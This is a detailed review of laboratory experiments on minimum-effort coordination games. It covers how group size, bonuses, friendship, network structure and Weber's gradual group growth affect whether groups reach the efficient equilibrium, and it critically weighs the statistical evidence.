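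The list is weaker support for this than it looks, because a change qualifies if it raises effort at all when everything else stays the same. A change that raises a group's minimum from 1 to 2 counts as much as one that raises it from 1 to 7. Devetag and Ortmann also concede that a survey of experiments can hardly settle how widespread coordination failure is, since almost nobody has matched the payoffs in these games to data from real organizations.

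Some of the most encouraging cases come from easier games. In one experiment, people in a pool of eight were paired to play 75 rounds of stag hunt, with slightly different payoffs each round. By the last ten rounds, about 90 percent of choices were efficient, even when the safe choice paid more than half as much as successful cooperation. But each player depended on only one partner per round. In another experiment, groups of five and seven drifted toward high effort when they could choose among 101 levels, but their pay depended on the second-lowest or fourth-lowest choice, so one person couldn't keep a group at low effort.

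For groups of six or more whose pay depends on the minimum effort, Devetag and Ortmann's survey matches Weber's table. It cites four teams that used the 1990 payoffs in control groups of 6 to 14 people, and all four saw effort unravel. Large groups therefore normally fail under the standard conditions, and the survey's claim depends on whether some change in those conditions can prevent this.

Charging people to play is one change that has worked. Gérard Cachon and Camerer charged subjects a fixed fee, and Devetag and Ortmann report that this overcame coordination failure completely. If the fee exceeds the payoff from a low common choice, anyone who chooses low is certain to lose money, and players presumably expect the others to avoid a certain loss too.

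### Cheaper effort and a temporary bonus

In theory, a group is more likely to reach 7 when effort costs less, and larger groups need a lower cost to get there. Goeree and Holt tested the effect of cost in games with two and three players who changed partners between rounds. Players reached the efficient outcome significantly more often when effort cost less.

This supports the theory only at sizes where some groups succeed anyway. Under the potential rule, halving the 1990 cost to 5 cents a step would raise the borderline group size from two to four, and a group of eight would still be well above it. If the rule is right, cheaper effort would raise the size at which groups start to fail but wouldn't remove the limit. The only evidence from much larger groups is the 1990 stage in which effort was free, an extreme case.

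*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) instead changed the benefit of effort, after groups had already failed to coordinate. Subjects in groups of four played employees of a firm, and each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. An employee earned 200 experimental pesetas, minus 5 for each hour they worked hard, plus a bonus for each hour worked hard by the employee who did the least. In the first ten rounds the bonus was 6, so ten more hours cost an employee 50 pesetas and returned 60 if everyone else matched them.

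With so little to gain, moving up from zero raises a player's expected earnings only if the chance that all three others will move is above five in six. If the others decide independently, each must be 94 percent likely to move. Most groups failed, as Brandts and Cooper intended. The minimum was zero in 71 percent of cases over these ten rounds, though a few groups climbed to 40 hours.

In rounds 11 to 20, Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus from 6 to 8, 10 or 14, with about ten groups in each treatment, half in Barcelona and half in Cleveland. Coordination improved, but large increases helped no more than small ones. Control groups, which heard the old bonus announced again, didn't recover. When the researchers later cut the bonus from 14 to 10 or back to 6, the groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. Raising the bonus ten rounds later still helped, but less.

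If the higher payoffs had caused the increase in effort, a bonus of 14 should have raised effort more than a bonus of 8. For a worker to expect to gain by raising effort, each of the other three must be about 85 percent likely to do the same at a bonus of 8, and about 71 percent likely at 14. (The paper gives 76 percent for 14, but this doesn't follow from its payoffs.) Brandts and Cooper think the bonus increase worked mainly as a signal that reached everyone at once and gave them a reason to move together. Almost everyone responded at first, and those who hadn't often followed once they saw others working harder.

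The result also bears on whether past success can sustain high effort in a group. With four players and an effort cost of 5 an hour, the potential is highest at full effort only if the bonus is above 20, and the bonus never exceeded 14. A logit equilibrium with little noise would therefore predict effort near zero throughout. Brandts and Cooper fitted a noisy-choice equilibrium and two learning models to their data, and none reproduced the strong response to the bonus increase. Crawford's view that groups can settle wherever their past has brought them fits the results better, at least over the ten rounds after each bonus cut.

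All of these groups had four members. The nearest comparison for larger groups is the free-effort stage of 1990, after which effort collapsed when the cost returned. Size may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in what players could learn about one another. In the bonus rounds, unlike the free-effort stage, effort cost something, so a high choice showed that a player would pay for it. The employees also saw all four choices after each round, and in a related study Brandts and Cooper found recovery much less likely when players saw only the minimum. A signal is also less likely to move everyone in a larger group. If each person independently has a 95 percent chance of responding, all four members of a small group respond 81 percent of the time, and all fifteen members of a large one respond 46 percent of the time.

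### Playing for longer

Among experiments with nearly standard conditions, large groups did best in one that Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart published in 1998. Groups of eight chose among nine effort levels for 10, 30 or 90 rounds. More rounds should help because a player with 90 rounds ahead can afford to lose money on high effort in a few of them if the others eventually follow.

Berninghaus and Ehrhart kept the total stakes the same across games of different lengths, so a round in the longest game was worth a ninth as much as one in the shortest. Weber thought the lower stakes explained their result. In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) tested game length and stakes separately. They ran groups of four in Copenhagen for 10 or 50 rounds, with stakes per round that were either low or five times higher. In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to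 Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) also had eight groups of four strangers play for 50 rounds.

The table compares these results. The trust column shows how likely each other player must be to choose the highest effort for that choice to earn more on average than the lowest effort, calculated as it was earlier for the 1990 payoffs.

| Experiment | Group size | Rounds | Trust needed | Groups | Groups at the efficient equilibrium at the end |
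|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Berninghaus and Ehrhart** | 8 | 10 | 0.91 | 6 | 1 |
| **Berninghaus and Ehrhart** | 8 | 30 | 0.91 | 6 | 3 |
| **Berninghaus and Ehrhart** | 8 | 90 | 0.91 | 6 | 5 |
| **Gärtner and colleagues** | 4 | 10 | 0.87 | 38 | 3 |
| **Gärtner and colleagues** | 4 | 50 | 0.87 | 40 | 4 |
| **Gächter and colleagues** | 4 | 50 | 0.94 | 8 | 0 |

Gärtner and colleagues found that neither the number of rounds nor the stakes mattered. Four of 36 groups reached the highest effort with low stakes, and three of 42 did with high stakes. Their payoffs were harsher than Berninghaus and Ehrhart's, but their groups were smaller, so the value in the trust column is slightly lower. In Gächter and colleagues' check, all eight groups got stuck at the lowest effort, six by the fourth round, another by the tenth and the last by the twenty-second.

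Players in the two main experiments made similar choices at first but diverged later. In Berninghaus and Ehrhart's 90-round game, players at their group's minimum raised their number the next round 62 percent of the time. In Gärtner and colleagues' 50-round games, they did so 8 percent of the time with high stakes and 19 percent with low stakes. Players above the minimum were also much more likely to lower their number in the 50-round games than in the 90-round game.

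One feature of the older design may explain part of this. In the 90-round game, players had ten seconds to choose, and if they did nothing, the computer repeated their last number. That would keep some high choices in place for longer and give players at the bottom more time to catch up. The gap could also be due to chance. If the number of rounds made no difference and six of the twelve groups in the shortest and longest games were going to succeed anyway, a gap as large as one success against five would arise about 8 percent of the time.

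Five successes out of six still show that groups of eight can reach the highest effort level without starting small. But the larger and better-controlled experiment found no benefit from more rounds in groups of four, so playing more rounds is not a reliable way to help groups of either size.

### Danes and friends

Changing who plays has had larger effects than changing how long they play. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) ran standard ten-round games with 170 people in Copenhagen, in groups of four, six and nine. The groups often reached the efficient equilibrium, even with six members, whereas none of the ten groups of six in Weber's table did.

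Engelmann and Normann attribute this success to the subjects, because experiments with the same design in other countries had gone much worse. In their sample, groups with a higher share of Danes also had higher minimum efforts. If they are right, the size at which groups begin to fail depends on where the experimenter recruits, and among Danes it is above six. But their five treatments had only four to eight groups each, and their main claim covers groups of up to six, although they also ran groups of nine.

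Gärtner and colleagues, working in the same city, also found that Danes chose higher numbers in the first round, but groups with more Danes didn't coordinate better in the end. The difference in first choices became too small to distinguish from zero once they accounted for traits such as trust, on which the Danish subjects scored higher. Only 7 of their 78 groups of four reached the top. To justify choosing 7 under their payoffs, a player needs each of the others to be 87 percent likely to choose it, the same figure as for a group of six under the 1990 payoffs. A Danish advantage that helped groups of six reach the top in one experiment should therefore have helped these smaller groups too.

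Gächter and colleagues studied ties within the group instead of nationality. They invited students to come in fours who all knew one another, kept 47 of these groups of friends together, and formed another 18 groups by mixing people from different foursomes. Each person rated how close they felt to each of the others, from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the lowest rating each of the four members gave to get an index of "group cohesion."

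The game had five effort levels and used Brandts and Cooper's low bonus. Sixteen of the 18 mixed groups were at the lowest effort by the eighth and last round. The 16 groups with a cohesion above 4 started higher and held their level. An independent laboratory in Birmingham repeated the experiment with 69 groups and found the same pattern. Using both samples, Gächter and colleagues estimate that a group with a cohesion of 1 has a 93 percent chance of ending at the lowest effort, and a group with a cohesion of 7 has less than a 12 percent chance. No group in the original sample scored above 5.5, so the estimate for a cohesion of 7 relies heavily on extrapolation.

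The students chose their own friends, so these results are correlations, and close groups may differ from others in ways unrelated to closeness. Gächter and colleagues checked for some of these differences, and cohesion still predicted effort after they accounted for how alike the members were on 15 characteristics, including age, income and political attitudes. Friends might also have planned to split their winnings, which would make high effort safer, so the researchers tested the effect of sharing among strangers. Strangers who were certain to share everything equally reached an average minimum of 2.73 out of 5, but the average was barely above 1 when the chance of sharing was 50 percent.

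Players in the Birmingham sessions also reported the minimum they expected. Friends seem to be less doubtful about what the others will do, and players' expectations accounted for a little over half of the estimated effect of cohesion. Players' concern for one another accounted for another quarter, apparently only because it raised their expectations.

Friendship can make up for a good deal of risk. With these payoffs, the highest effort is worth choosing only if each of the other three is 94 percent likely to choose it, about the same probability that a group of twelve needs under the 1990 payoffs. Strangers needed a bonus of 22 instead of 6 to do as well as the researchers expect from a group with a cohesion of 6. But the experiments included no groups larger than four. A group of four has only six pairs who need to be close, while a group of fifteen has 105, and a single member who feels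 distant from the rest and expects little of them can lower the minimum. Close ties probably raise the size at which groups fail, but they also become harder to maintain as a group grows.

### Depending on only a few others

In the games above, every player's pay depends on everyone in the group. In a 2017 experiment with 421 participants at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, each player instead earned a return on the lowest number among their own and those of the particular members they depended on. Each step of effort cost 2 Australian dollars and each step in that minimum returned 3, a harsher ratio than in 1990. Groups stayed together for ten rounds.

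In the simplest arrangement, the players formed a chain in which each depended only on the player before. In a denser version, each player depended on everyone before them. The experimenters then added one link to each arrangement, so that the first player depended on the last. The table gives the average choice in the final round for groups of six, with ten groups in each arrangement. These are averages of individual choices, so the minima would be lower.

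| Each player depends on | First player depends on nobody | First player depends on the last |
|---|---|---|
| **The player before** | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| **All players before** | 6.72 | 2.08 |

Without the extra link, the first player does best to choose 7 whatever anyone else does. The second player can work this out and choose 7 too, and so on along the line, so everyone choosing 7 is the only equilibrium. The experimenters also ran two groups of twelve in the denser arrangement, and in the last round all 24 people chose 7.

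The added link closes a loop, so any outcome in which all players choose the same number from 1 to 7 is again an equilibrium, and doubt about one player can spread around the loop and lower that player's own choice. When each player depended on one other, the size of the loop made no clear difference. Final choices averaged 4.5 in pairs, 4.1 in groups of three and four, and 4.9 in groups of six. Depending on more people did lower effort, as the bottom row of the table shows. In the standard game everyone else depends on each new member, and this seems to do more harm than group size itself.

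One reliable player was not enough. The experimenters added a seventh person to the groups of six with a loop. This person depended on nobody and so could safely choose 7. The other six did no better, even when one of them depended on the newcomer.

Removing the loops therefore removed the size effect in groups of up to twelve players, but only by replacing the coordination problem with a game that has a single equilibrium. This works for an assembly line, where a worker may depend only on the people earlier in the line. The dike owners of Anarchia can't do this, because a low dike anywhere floods everyone.

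## Can an efficient large group be grown from a pair?

The landowners of Anarchia all face their problem at once, but few real groups start at full size. A firm may begin with two founders and hire its twelfth employee years later. Weber thought this might explain why large groups often coordinate well outside the laboratory. Pairs who stay together usually reach 7, so an experimenter could start with a pair, wait until it succeeds, and then add people slowly, showing each newcomer the group's past results. Weber worked on this idea in his doctoral thesis, *Interdependence in organizations and laboratory groups* (2000), and his 2006 article reports the main experiment.

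### What one more person changes

Suppose eleven people have chosen 7 for many periods, and each is certain that the other ten will choose it again. When a twelfth person joins, the incumbents are unsure only about the newcomer's choice. For each incumbent, 7 is a better bet than 1 if the newcomer is more than 50 percent likely to choose 7. Twelve strangers who start together would each need to be 94 percent sure that each of the others will choose 7.

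Much of this advantage disappears if several people join at once. Each incumbent must be 71 percent sure of each entrant if two join, 84 percent if four join, and 93 percent if ten join a pair, which is hardly better than starting with twelve strangers.

The entrant has a harder decision because they depend on all eleven incumbents. If they have watched the group choose 7 period after period, they have good reason to think its members understand the game and want to stay at 7. But they may still wonder whether the incumbents trust them to choose 7, so it helps if everyone knows that the entrant has seen the record, and knows that everyone else knows it.

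The incumbents must also remain sure of one another. If an incumbent thinks each of the other ten is 99 percent likely to stay at 7, they need to be 55 percent sure that the entrant will choose 7 for it to be a better bet than 1. If they think each is 95 percent likely to stay, they need to be 84 percent sure of the entrant, and at 93 percent, 1 is the better bet even if they are certain of the entrant. So an entrant can unsettle a group without doing anything wrong, if each incumbent suspects that another is nervous.

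Even odds justify choosing 7 once but are too low to grow a group. Going from two to twelve people takes ten successful entries. If each entrant independently has a 50 percent chance of choosing 7, all ten will choose it about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent they succeed about a third of the time, and at 99 percent about nine times in ten.

### Weber's experiment

For each session, Weber brought twelve students together, numbered them from 1 to 12 and tested their understanding of the game. In the five control sessions described earlier, all twelve played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 every time. In twelve other sessions, with 144 new subjects, only players 1 and 2 played at first, and the others joined later until all twelve were playing.

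Each of these sessions lasted 22 periods and followed one of three growth paths. The pair played alone for five or six periods. A third player then joined, and the group stayed at three for two or four periods. The rest usually joined one at a time, though on the third path the last two joined together. Every group reached twelve in period 18 or 19, which left four or five periods at full size. All the players received the schedule at the beginning, so they knew when each person would join.

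Subjects waiting to play earned a fixed amount each period. Weber told them that the amount was positive and fair but didn't say what it was, because a known figure might have influenced their choices. To show that it didn't depend on what happened in the game, he put it in an envelope at the front of the room, which he opened at the end. The subjects therefore couldn't compare their earnings in the group with what they would get by waiting. They also couldn't refuse to join.

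The sessions differed in what the entrants knew. In nine of them, the people waiting to join sat in the same room and saw the minimum on the board after each period. The last of these informed entrants had watched at least 17 periods before joining. Everyone handed in a slip of paper every period, including those who weren't playing yet, so that nobody could tell who was in the group. In the other three sessions, the people waiting sat in another room and joined without knowing any past minima.

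The table gives the average minimum at each stage.

| Session | Entrants saw past minima | 2 players | 3 players | 4–6 players | 7–11 players | First period with 12 | All periods with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| **2** | Yes | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5 | 4.2 |
| **3** | Yes | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| **4** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.5 |
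| **5** | Yes | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| **6** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| **7** | Yes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| **8** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.8 |
| **9** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| **10** | No | 5.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| **11** | No | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| **12** | No | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

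The pairs did as well as expected. Eleven of the twelve reached 7 for at least two periods in a row before anyone joined them, and the twelfth, in session 7, settled at 6.

Three of the nine groups with informed entrants (sessions 4, 8 and 9) then kept a minimum of 7 up to twelve players. All 30 of their entrants therefore chose 7 the first time they played, compared with 31 percent of people in the large groups of 1990. By Weber's count, five of the nine groups kept a minimum of at least 3 for two or more periods with twelve players. Three others were already at 1 when they reached twelve. The remaining group, in session 7, reached twelve with a minimum of 4 and fell to 1 by its fourth period at that size.

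Of the eight informed groups whose pair had reached 7, three got through all ten entries without the minimum falling. We would expect roughly this result if each entrant had about a nine in ten chance of leaving the minimum at 7, so a few unreliable people would be enough to explain the failures.

Even the groups that failed lasted longer than usual. When entrants were informed, every session whose minimum had fallen to 1 by the time it reached twelve players had kept it above 1 until the group had at least nine members. In Weber's table of earlier experiments, all the groups of eight or more had a minimum of 1 by the fifth period.

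All three groups with uninformed entrants collapsed. Their minimum had fallen below 7 by the time they had four members and to 1 by the time they had eight. In each group, at least six of the ten entrants chose a number below 7 the first time they played, so the collapse was not due to a single unusual entrant.

Weber ran these three sessions at Carnegie Mellon University after the others, at the suggestion of two referees. The timing and location could in principle explain the difference. But he also ran sessions 8 and 9 there, and those groups did best of all, so it is unlikely that Carnegie Mellon students were simply worse at the game.

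### Did the large groups stay at 7?

Only one of the three groups that reached twelve members with a minimum effort of 7 stayed at 7 to the end. In session 4, the minimum was 7 for two periods and 4 for the last two. In session 8, it was 7 for four periods and fell to 1 in the last. In session 2, it was 5 until the last period, when it also fell to 1.

Weber calls this an end-of-experiment effect and says it is common in these games. The usual reason for defecting in a final period doesn't apply, since under his payoffs someone who drops from 7 to 1 while everyone else stays at 7 earns 30 cents instead of 90. But the others lose 30 cents each, so the person who dropped finishes the period 60 cents ahead of them. He suggests that a few people may have wanted to do better than the others, or expected somebody else to drop.

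These groups had reached 7 while effort was costly, so they provide a test that the 1990 groups couldn't. The group in session 9 stayed at 7, and the group in session 8 stayed there until the last period. This favors Crawford's model over the potential rule, but four or five periods are too few to rule out a slow decline, and the falls in the last period leave it unclear how firmly these groups had settled.

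### Why it matters what the entrant has seen

Weber's model adds new players to Crawford's, in which everyone moves part of the way from their last choice toward the last minimum, with an error that shrinks over time. Incumbents behave as before. An uninformed entrant makes a private guess, like anyone playing for the first time. An informed entrant makes the same guess but then adjusts it toward the last minimum:

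**first choice = own guess + β × (last minimum − own guess) + error**

Suppose Andy and Babs are at 7 when Carl joins them. Carl would choose 5 if he hadn't seen the group's record. If he has seen it and β is one half, he moves halfway from 5 to 7 and chooses 6. Dawn, who would start at 4, joins next. If Carl was informed, the minimum is now 6, and Dawn chooses 5 if she has seen the record and 4 if she hasn't. The minimum falls each time someone joins, but it falls less when the entrants know the group's record.

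The second difference is that errors keep shrinking as the group grows if everyone in it knows the full record, but become larger for all players, including the incumbents, if anyone joins without knowing it. Weber means the larger errors to represent the extra doubt that an uninformed person brings into the group.

From these assumptions he proves that, in every period, a group that starts small and adds only informed entrants is at least as likely to have a minimum above any given level as a group that starts at the final size. The same is true of its members' choices. This is because the growing group begins with fewer people, so its first minimum tends to be higher. Its errors are also never larger than the fixed-size group's, and its members never adjust downward faster. Finally, it never has more members, so there are never more chances for somebody to choose too low.

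Uninformed entrants violate the second of these conditions. When they join, everyone's errors get larger and there are more people to make them, so the minimum effort can fall far enough to eliminate the small group's lead. A second proof covers two groups that both add only informed entrants. If one group starts smaller than the other, never outgrows it and never adds more people in a period, it does at least as well.

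The effect of uninformed entrants is partly built into the model, since Weber assumes that their arrival makes everyone less certain. But the earlier arithmetic supports his conclusion without that assumption. If entrants choose like the beginners in the 1990 experiments, each has a 31 percent chance of choosing 7, well below the 50 percent an incumbent needs to justify choosing 7. In each of Weber's three sessions with uninformed entrants, at most four of the ten entrants chose 7 the first time they played, so incumbents who expected this were right to lower their numbers.

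The best sessions did better than the proofs guarantee. The proofs rank a grown group above a fixed one but don't imply that either will stay above 1, which Weber notes requires the errors to die out. In the example, each entrant who would naturally start low lowers the minimum a little, so ten of them in a row would bring it well below 7. Someone whose own guess is 4 would choose 7 only if β, the weight on the group's record, were above 0.8. The 30 entrants who all chose 7 must therefore have followed the record very closely or been unusually optimistic.

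### Groups that learned to expect a fall

The model's incumbents respond only to the last minimum, but real players know that someone is about to join and can react beforehand. Weber noticed this in session 1, where the group seemed to learn from its first few entries that the minimum falls by 1 whenever someone joins. In later periods several members lowered their numbers in advance, which made the expectation come true.

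A precedent in this game is usually a level, such as "we choose 7." In session 1 it was a rule that the minimum falls when someone joins. Such a rule could do more damage than a single fall, because each new entry then brings another fall, even if the entrant would have chosen a high number. The timing of the falls fits the idea that entries are risky. Over the twelve growth sessions the minimum fell 34 times, and 24 of these falls came in a period when someone joined. Only one came during a pause in growth, and the other nine came before growth began or after it had ended.

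Weber describes an even stranger case from a separate experiment, in which one subject decided how fast the group grew. This group came to expect the minimum to fall whenever somebody joined and to rise by exactly 1 in every period when nobody did. In the later periods, all twelve people followed this pattern precisely.

It is remarkable for a large group to raise its minimum step by step, since everyone choosing the minimum has to raise their choice at the same time. In this group, a pause in growth served as the signal to do so. The evidence comes from a single group, but it suggests that a pause can let a group recover if its members have learned to treat it as that signal.

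### Who sets the pace?

That group belonged to an unpublished study of four sessions, which Weber summarizes in the 2006 article. In each session one subject played a "manager" who decided when to add people. All four managers at first added them too quickly, and the minimum dropped. Two then started over and grew their groups more slowly. Both ended with twelve people and a high minimum, 6 in one group and 7 in the other.

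Weber concludes that the speed of growth may matter, and that the people managing it may not see at first that they need to go slowly. He also suspects that a fixed schedule is not the best way to grow a group. On a schedule, the next person joins even after a bad period, while a manager can wait until the minimum recovers.

This evidence is thin. Two successes in four sessions is not clearly better than three in nine, and the managers who started over had participants who had already learned from the first attempt. Still, the successes show that a group can recover from an early failure. The two managers changed the pace as well as the group's recent record, which may be why their groups did better than the large groups of 1990 did after the free-effort stage.

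The main experiment doesn't test the speed of growth, because its three growth paths are similar and none is fast. Even if we treat them as a test, the outcomes on each path are mixed. When they reached twelve players, the two groups on the first path had minima of 1 and 5, the two on the second had 1 and 7, and the five informed groups on the third had 1, 3, 4, 7 and 7.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

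Weber compares the three kinds of session in each group's fourth period with twelve players. In that period, 30 percent of the subjects in the informed groups chose 7, against 5 percent in the control groups and none in the uninformed ones. The average choice was 3.89 in the informed groups, 3.18 in the control groups and 1.02 in the uninformed ones. The difference in average choice between the informed and control groups is statistically significant (p = 0.02) if each person's choice counts as a separate observation.

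It shouldn't, as Weber acknowledges, because the members of a group have all reacted to the same minima. He therefore also runs a test that treats each session as one observation and uses only the minimum:

| Type of session | Sessions | Minima in the fourth period with 12 players |
|---|---|---|
| **Started with twelve** | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| **Grown, informed entrants** | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
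| **Grown, uninformed entrants** | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

On this test, the informed groups do better than the control groups (p just under 0.1) and the uninformed groups (p about 0.07). Both tests are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the direction he predicted. Two-tailed tests would give roughly 0.18 and 0.12. The main comparison is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Weber calls the test extremely conservative because it treats twelve people as one observation, but that is the right way to count, since one person can set the minimum for all twelve. With so few sessions, the test was unlikely to detect even a fairly large effect.

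A simpler comparison gives much the same result. Three of the nine informed groups had a minimum of 7 with twelve players, and none of the five control groups did. If growth made no difference and three of these fourteen groups were going to reach 7 anyway, all three would be among the nine grown groups 23 percent of the time. Adding the fourteen groups of eight or more in Weber's table of earlier experiments, none of which reached 7, lowers that chance to under 3 percent. But those groups played in other laboratories, and the table leaves out Berninghaus and Ehrhart's groups of eight, most of which reached the efficient outcome when they played for 90 rounds.

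The case for growth therefore depends a good deal on how unusual the three best sessions were. Groups of twelve that start together almost never get near 7 under these payoffs, and Weber's control groups never had a minimum above 4, so three grown groups at 7 are hard to explain if growth does nothing. But nine sessions are far too few to tell whether growth works a tenth, a third or half of the time.

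### What later experiments add

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with twelve people, the same payoffs and the same two kinds of entrant. But several researchers, including Weber, have tested parts of the idea in other games.

The closest test of growth speed is *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014). It used a public-good game, in which each player divides 20 units between themselves and a common account. The experimenters multiply the amount in the common account and share it equally among the players. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

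Each set of six people played once together. The two who had contributed most then formed a pair, and the other four formed a separate group, which contributed much less. Later all four joined the pair, either at once (fast growth) or one every second period (slow growth). Each condition had 14 sets. In the six periods after growth was complete, contributions averaged 9.7 units with slow growth and 5.7 with fast growth. The p-value is 0.07 with each set as one observation. Contributions declined in both conditions, which is normal in this game.

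Much of the difference arose before anyone moved. The experimenters announced the schedule three periods in advance, and in those periods the pairs expecting fast growth contributed 10.0 units, while those expecting slow growth contributed 15.5. The fast-growth pairs had already been contributing slightly less before the announcement, though that gap could easily be due to chance. As in session 1 of the 2006 experiment, incumbents seem to have reacted to the entry they expected. If so, announcing slow growth may reassure the people already in the group, while announcing fast growth may lead them to give up early.

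In a third condition, the members of the growing group voted on how many people to admit. They admitted too few, the opposite of the mistake Weber's managers made. Contributions stayed high, but the groups stopped growing at a medium size when larger groups could have earned more. Recently admitted members opposed further growth most strongly. Ranehill and colleagues found that average profits were about as low as under fast growth.

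McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can’t Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, tested how newcomers affect coordination and whether it helps when newcomers and incumbents can see each other's past play. They had 192 students play a minimum-effort game in groups of four for ten periods, then replaced two members of most groups with two people from another group. Group size stayed the same, so any change came from the newcomers. Over the next nine periods, choices averaged 6.85 in groups that kept their members, 5.86 in groups with two newcomers who knew nothing about the others, and 6.38 in groups where newcomers and incumbents had seen how the others had played.

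Their data don't clearly support their conclusion that information helps only if both sides have it. When only one side had the information, the average was 6.13, about halfway between the averages in the other two conditions and not statistically distinguishable from either. Their tests also treat each person as a separate observation, although there were only twelve groups in each condition. The safer conclusion is that newcomers lowered effort and that sharing records made up for some of the drop.

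McCarter and Sheremeta also asked the students what they expected the others to choose. When a group that had done poorly received uninformed newcomers, people expected the newcomers to choose higher numbers than the old member who remained with them. New arrivals can therefore bring out doubts that the incumbents already have about one another. The same problem appears in the arithmetic above, where a group whose members are only 93 percent sure of each other can't safely add even one person.

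Other experiments let players form and enlarge groups themselves, but they also change the game. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient large-size coordination via voluntary group formation*, used a minimum-effort game in which players could leave a group or merge it with another. Large efficient groups formed in most of their communities. Players in the groups that became the cores of larger ones seemed to share an understanding that nobody would panic over an occasional dip in the minimum. Charness and Yang (2014), in *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups*, report similar success in a public-good game with voting. In both experiments, people could leave a bad group and larger groups could earn more, neither of which was true for Weber's subjects. Salmon and Weber (2017), in *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*,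 found that admitting no more than one person per period helped an efficient group stay efficient.

This evidence makes it more likely that gradual growth can help, but it doesn't tell us how often a group like Weber's would reach twelve players at 7. Laboratory results in economics don't always replicate. *Best practices in replication* describes a project published in 2016 that reran 18 experiments from two leading economics journals and replicated 11. One of the seven failures was a 2011 minimum-effort study of whether a shared group identity helps players coordinate. The project covered articles from 2011 to 2014, so it didn't include Weber's, which is older.

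A proper repeat would need 360 people, which would not be very expensive. If a third of grown groups reach 7 and groups that start with twelve never do, we would expect 15 sessions of each kind to give five successes against none. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

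## Whom can a well-coordinated group admit, and can it exclude?

Weber's entrants had never played the game before they joined, and his incumbents had to accept them. Real groups usually have more choice about whom to admit, and their applicants usually have experience in other groups. A company that hires from a badly run competitor may get people who learned there that extra effort is wasted. But it can also turn applicants down, take them on slowly, or dismiss those who do too little.

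### Entrants from a group that failed

Salmon and Weber let members of a poorly coordinated group move into an efficiently coordinated one. Both groups had played a coordination game whose equilibria, like those of the minimum-effort game, rank from best to worst. In some sessions people could move freely, in others only one person could enter per period, and in others applicants had to pass a quiz. Two more treatments combined the quota and the quiz in different ways.

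Both limits helped the better group stay efficient. In an earlier version, *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing environments* (2011), Salmon and Weber add that combining them brought no further benefit. They also found that entrants behaved better when entry was limited, but that the limits did more to keep the incumbents' behavior good.

This is surprising if a limit is meant to keep out people who would choose low numbers. It is less surprising given Weber's session 1 and Ranehill and colleagues' experiment, where incumbents seem to have reacted before the newcomers arrived. Incumbents have even more reason to do so when many newcomers are coming from a group with a poor record.

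Salmon and Weber say the later version shows that the two limits work for different reasons. The quota may reduce the number of doubtful people incumbents face at one time, while the quiz may change what incumbents expect of each one. If so, a group that can test its applicants well could grow faster than one that can't.

### Merging two small groups

In a merger, the newcomers arrive together and have their own history of playing as a group. Knez and Camerer merged pairs of three-person groups in their 1994 experiment, and 80 percent of the resulting groups of six ended at the lowest effort. The row for groups of six in Weber's table has the same figure and comes from the same experiment, so those groups had probably also begun as groups of three.

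Fehr (2011), in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, looked for a way to prevent such failures in an experiment with 204 students in Berlin. They played Brandts and Cooper's game with a bonus of 8. Each player earned 320 points a period if everyone chose an effort of 40, the highest level, and 200 points if everyone chose 0.

The students first played ten periods in groups of three. By the tenth, 19 percent of the groups had a minimum of 40 and 35 percent had a minimum of 0. Fehr then ranked the four groups in each session by their latest minimum and merged the first with the third and the second with the fourth. He told each group the latest minimum of the group it was joining, and the new groups of six played ten more periods. From then on, players saw how many people had chosen each number.

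The merger makes high effort riskier even if players' expectations about each other person stay the same. To prefer 40 to 0, a player must believe there is at least a 62.5 percent chance that everyone else will choose 40. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 79 percent likely to choose 40 in a group of three, and 91 percent likely in a group of six.

Members of both groups tried at first to make the merger work. The better group's record led members of the worse groups to raise their effort almost to the better group's previous minimum. Among members of the better groups, 55 percent kept their effort the same and 20 percent raised it. Only one of the ten merged groups that could not communicate started with a minimum of 0. But effort soon fell, and most of these six-person groups settled on a low equilibrium.

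In eight other merged groups, each member sent a free, nonbinding message before each choice, announcing a number, and then saw how many people had announced each number. At first, 31 percent of the messages were untrue, usually because the sender chose less effort than announced. Most groups still reached the efficient equilibrium within a few periods. In the groups that failed, members never agreed on what to announce, and half their messages were untrue by the second period.

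In the remaining 16 groups, messages cost each member 20 points a period. Every member voted on whether to have them, and the experimenter carried out the vote of one member chosen at random. The fee was less than the 30 points each person gains when the whole group moves up one level, but only 49 of the 96 players voted for messages. Of those who had chosen less than 20 in their last period as a group of three, 69 percent voted for messages, compared with 36 percent of those who had chosen more than 20.

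People whose groups had done well were the least worried about the merger. Fehr suggests they thought coordination was easy because they had never seen it fail. They ignored the other group's record when they voted. Afterward, those who had used messages successfully rated messages as less important than their new partners did.

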